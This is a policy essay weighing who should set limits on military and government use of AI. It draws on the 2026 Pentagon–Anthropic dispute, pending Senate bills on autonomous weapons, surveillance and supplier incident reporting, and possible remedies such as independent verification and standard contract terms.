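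If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. Lawmakers would need to pair the deadline with a duty to keep and review logs of what agents do. They might also limit how far prosecutors can use a prompt report against the company that made it, since a company that expects punishment for every admission will be slower to conclude that an incident occurred. Trust would matter more after the first notice, when officials need the company's engineers to explain what the agent did and help check that it can't happen again.

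## Who should set the limits on government use of AI?

Safety tests can show a model's capabilities, but someone still has to decide how a government may use it. The Pentagon and Anthropic both accepted that some uses should be off limits, but disagreed about who has the authority to choose them. The executive branch, the supplier, the legislature and the courts each have a claim to that authority.

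### Four claims to authority

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should set the limits, within the law. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes an official who said, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." An officer who has to remember each supplier's forbidden uses may hesitate at the wrong moment. The law also binds that officer regardless of the contract.

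Altman argues more broadly that a democratically elected government should outrank "unelected private companies", and he is "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). But he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". On mass surveillance, he would therefore put his own reading of the Constitution above that of elected lawmakers, which is close to what Amodei did.

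The main objection is that the executive writes many of the rules it promises to follow. The directive on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, and Trump ordered it revised during the dispute. Defenders can reply that Congress can overrule such a policy and voters can remove the president. But these checks work only if Congress and voters find out what the military does with AI, and much of that is classified.

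The supplier could set some of the limits. Amodei claims only that a company may decline to sell its product for some uses, not that it may direct military operations. The case is easiest to make when the product is unreliable, because the manufacturer often knows its faults best. Another argument concerns liberty. In an essay for CEPA, Elly Rostoum points out that Chinese law requires companies to support the state's objectives, while American companies can usually refuse or set conditions. If the US government punished companies for refusing, it would reduce that difference.

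The objection to letting a supplier set limits is that nobody elected it, and that its refusal amounts to control if no one else can supply the product, as was nearly true of Claude on classified systems in February. Amodei's defenders can answer that the Pentagon could fix this by buying from more companies, as it has since done. But on that argument, a refusal is easiest to defend when the government can buy elsewhere, and that is also when it is least likely to prevent the use the supplier objects to.

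Some argue that Congress should set the limits. According to Albergotti, Lawfare complained that "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO" was setting rules that Congress should write. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) also calls for legislation. Support extends beyond the left. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which asks Congress to protect human authority over lethal weapons, cites Vice President Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. A statute would bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers, and it would remain in force when defence secretaries or chief executives change.

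Legislatures are slow to write rules, though, and may be just as slow to relax them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, said the challenge would be loosening restrictions in time as AI improves. Congress can revise its rules in the defence policy bill it passes every year, or tie a rule to performance so that it loosens once a system proves as accurate as a trained person.

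**The courts.** Judges would stop the others from exceeding their powers, which is what Anthropic asked them to do. Nobody proposes that judges write the limits themselves. They can demand evidence from reluctant officials, and they can act quickly, as Judge Lin did in March. But they can rule only on the disputes that someone brings, and they tend to defer to the military. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes the D.C. majority as finding that hearing from the company first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. By that reasoning, officials have less need to hear from a company if they have already made up their minds. The best reply is that Congress can leave judges less room to defer by writing more precise procurement laws.

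### Neuberger's middle position

In an essay for CNAS, Anne Neuberger combines several of these answers. She thinks Anthropic overreached, because a company with "zero accountability for protecting the nation" should not add restrictions to those set by Congress and the courts. But she thinks the government can't write good rules without the labs.

Her argument depends on labs and agencies knowing different things. Intelligence agencies look for both known targets and unknown ones, such as a lone attacker hiding among civilians. To find someone like that, they may have to search data about many innocent people. She says the rules for such searches are among the most complicated and most often reviewed in intelligence. A lab asked only to analyse bulk data may not understand why the agency needs the analysis, and the agency may not know how the model fails.

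She adds that US military culture strongly favours keeping a person in the loop when weapons are used, even though doctrine doesn't require it, and that weapons that operate without one go through extra reviews. She also expects AI to spare civilians by making some strikes more precise. If she is right, a supplier that refuses all weapons work may contribute to some deaths while preventing others.

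Technical knowledge matters in setting limits on military AI because a system's accuracy can change with conditions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early trials the Pentagon's Maven system identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snowfall, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent. An official who knew only the law of war might approve the system for use in winter without realizing how often it would be wrong.

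Neuberger is less convincing when she says that a company should lobby Congress if it finds the law inadequate. Anthropic had three days to answer Hegseth, and Congress would not have acted in that time. She could reply that other defence suppliers sell under current law while lobbying to improve it, and that a country facing authoritarian rivals can't wait until every supplier is satisfied with the law. That is reasonable for most products, but harder to accept for one whose arrival makes the existing law inadequate.

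She also doesn't say who would make officials ask whether a lawful use is wise, or disclose enough for citizens to judge. Her father fled Soviet-occupied Hungary, and she warns that the United States would lose what it is fighting for if it gave up its values to compete. That warning applies to officials at least as much as to companies.

### Missiles on the way

In early December 2025, Emil Michael asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and that Anthropic's models could stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons.

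People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei had outraged Michael by saying the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. A spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft of the company's contract language had allowed "missile defense and similar uses". When Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February, he repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

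This conversation was probably the basis for Michael's later claim in court that Anthropic wanted a call "in real time". The contract drafts could establish what the company offered in writing, but not what Amodei said in person.

If Anthropic did want a phone call, none of the four answers would justify it. A commander might have only minutes, and the company would know less about the attack than anyone on duty. The case is therefore a strong argument against letting a supplier approve uses one at a time, but a much weaker one against letting it rule out some uses in advance, provided it states clearly that missile defence is not one of them.

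Courts could do nothing until the attack was over, but Congress could write an exception beforehand. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has definitions that would suit one. "Local defense" means protecting a defined area or a valuable asset for a defined period. A "materiel target" can be a munition or an aircraft but never a person. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that the bill would bar "most" fully autonomous weapons, so it seems to allow some. Even so, a shield over the whole country might not count as local, and lawyers would have to resolve that before an attack.

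Both sides say they want Claude to be available for missile defence, so the hypothetical is little help in deciding who should have the final word. A harder test would be a use that the government considers lawful but the supplier considers wrong.

### A use that is lawful because the law is old

Amodei's example was the analysis of purchased data about Americans, such as the location records that military agencies have bought without a warrant. Rostoum gives another example, an imagined NSA linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. The agency would save such a rare person for its most important targets, so the shortage of linguists limits surveillance even where the law does not. A model that understands every dialect at once removes that limit.

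Suppose an agency lawfully collects a million hours of recordings a year and has 100 linguists, who can each listen to 1,500 hours in a year. Together they can hear 15 percent of the recordings, while a model could process all of them. The law that permitted the collection hasn't changed, but the lawmakers who voted for it may have assumed that most of the recordings would go unheard.

Under the Pentagon's answer, the agency may go ahead. Officials might decide that listening to everything was unwise, but they would be under pressure to find the next attacker, and nobody would blame them for using a legal tool.

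A supplier may notice the problem first, because it knows what its model has just made easy, and it can refuse the same day. But other suppliers are not bound by its refusal, so the agency can buy a different model. Congress can set limits that apply to everyone, but may take years to do so. Courts can act only if someone with a right to sue brings a case, and people rarely learn that a secret programme has processed their conversations.

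The supplier's refusal therefore makes most sense as a stopgap. The company declines the work, explains publicly what has changed, and leaves the lasting decision to Congress. It's unclear whether Amodei would accept leaving that decision to Congress. If Congress debated mass surveillance and expressly approved it, he could no longer object that the law had fallen behind, though he could still object that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic could still decline to sell on grounds of conscience, but it would be much more open to the complaint that it was overruling an elected legislature.

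### What Congress is considering

Senators have introduced several bills to limit the military's use of AI. The table draws on Just Security, MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* and The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

| Bill and sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | Ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, monitoring people in the United States, or using lethal force without human judgment | The Senate's draft defence bill has similar bans |
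| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June) | Require senior approval for high-consequence uses and notice to Congress | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| HALO Act (Schiff, June) | Make a named commander accountable for the use of force; protect whistleblowers | Introduced |
| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed, June) | Set testing rules and levels of human judgment for autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting | Main basis of the AI sections in the Senate's draft defence bill |
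| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Banks and Gillibrand, September) | Require security and incident reports from large AI suppliers | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee |

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that some command decisions are too consequential for machines, however well they perform. Her bill is slightly less strict about weapons, because it lets the defence secretary waive the ban on lethal autonomous force in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system makes no more errors than a human operator would.

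The annual defence policy bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, and the House passed its own version on 22 July. MeriTalk reported that the Senate was still stalled at that point. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were negotiating a final version in late November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were also trying to add chip export limits to the bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, though the new Democratic majorities could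 reintroduce it.

The Senate draft keeps Slotkin's three bans but drops her waiver. It would also require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses. But Arms Control Today finds the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, and notes that the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House bill is less prescriptive, but it would extend the Pentagon's autonomy directive to AI that plans operations or recommends targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change".

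It would cover more of what the military does now. In a sworn declaration that Just Security cites, the Pentagon's AI chief said xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped the military strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. Many teams may have reviewed targets in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills addresses the pace of such operations or specifies how much time a reviewer needs.

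#### Incident reports from suppliers

The Banks and Gillibrand bill, S. 5601, would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), these companies would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and significant vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

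The threshold could leave out important suppliers. The 2025 awards had ceilings of $200 million, but OpenAI valued its classified agreement at a few million dollars. If the Pentagon applied the threshold to actual spending rather than contract ceilings, a company could run a model on classified networks without having to file any reports.

These reports would also go only from the supplier to the Pentagon. The Pentagon would learn about the supplier's security and its models' behaviour, which would address Michael's fear of a hidden change to Claude, but neither the supplier nor the public would learn how the Pentagon uses the models. Gillibrand's earlier bill would do more to reveal that use. It would require the Pentagon to keep logs that investigators could audit, and to notify Congress 15 days before it first deploys a category of high-consequence AI or, in an emergency, within 48 hours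 afterwards.

### Which remedies would have helped in 2026?

**Having several interchangeable suppliers** would have prevented the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. If another model had already been working on its classified systems, the Pentagon could have switched when the talks failed and would have had little reason to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. But having other suppliers would not have prevented the blacklisting. xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, and he went ahead with the blacklisting after OpenAI signed too. Having several suppliers also doesn't protect any red line, since a customer can take a task that one company forbids to another company's model.

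Under **independent verification of use**, inspectors with security clearances would examine the logs. They would answer to neither the supplier nor the command using the model. This might have prevented the quarrel over the Maduro raid. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, and an alarmed Palantir executive told the Pentagon. An inspector could have told Anthropic whether the military had kept to the agreed terms, so the company would not have needed to question another contractor about a secret operation.

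Verification would not have ended the deadlock over surveillance, because an inspector checking for lawful use would approve the analysis that Amodei objected to. Inspectors also need money and access. The Senate draft gives an important testing role to a Pentagon office whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds, and Trump's November order on contractors' dealings with Congress could slow any inquiry by lawmakers.

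**Standard contract terms with a dispute procedure** would have dealt best with the missile question. The contract could have listed missile defence as a permitted use, defined "mass surveillance", and named an official to interpret the terms during an operation, leaving disputes until afterwards. It could also have required mediation before either side could end the agreement. Michael thought a deal was "very close" on 4 March, so a few more weeks might have produced one.

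The House defence bill contains a modest precedent. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, lists a provision for an ombudsman whom the Pentagon and its contractors could consult about intellectual property disputes. The scheme is voluntary, so Hegseth could easily have ignored a similar one for AI restrictions. Standard terms can also spread a bad rule as efficiently as a good one, and the "all lawful uses" clause is itself a standard term.

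Statutory limits would have removed at least part of the dispute from the negotiation. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* (2026) reports Slotkin's argument that the clash might not have happened if her bill's limits had already been law. That is plausible for surveillance, because "all lawful uses" would no longer have included the use that worried Amodei most. It is doubtful for weapons, because her bill and the Senate draft would require appropriate human judgment, which the Pentagon's own directive already required when Amodei refused. He wanted a ban on full autonomy with today's models, and neither text contains one.

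Limits on use would not have stopped Hegseth from designating Anthropic either, because that power comes from the procurement statutes. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress, Harris and Cho report that the government's actions have already made contractors cautious. Congress could narrow the statutes so that a restriction a supplier discloses before signing does not by itself count as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still turn down the contract, and it could still designate a supplier that hid how it enforced its restrictions.
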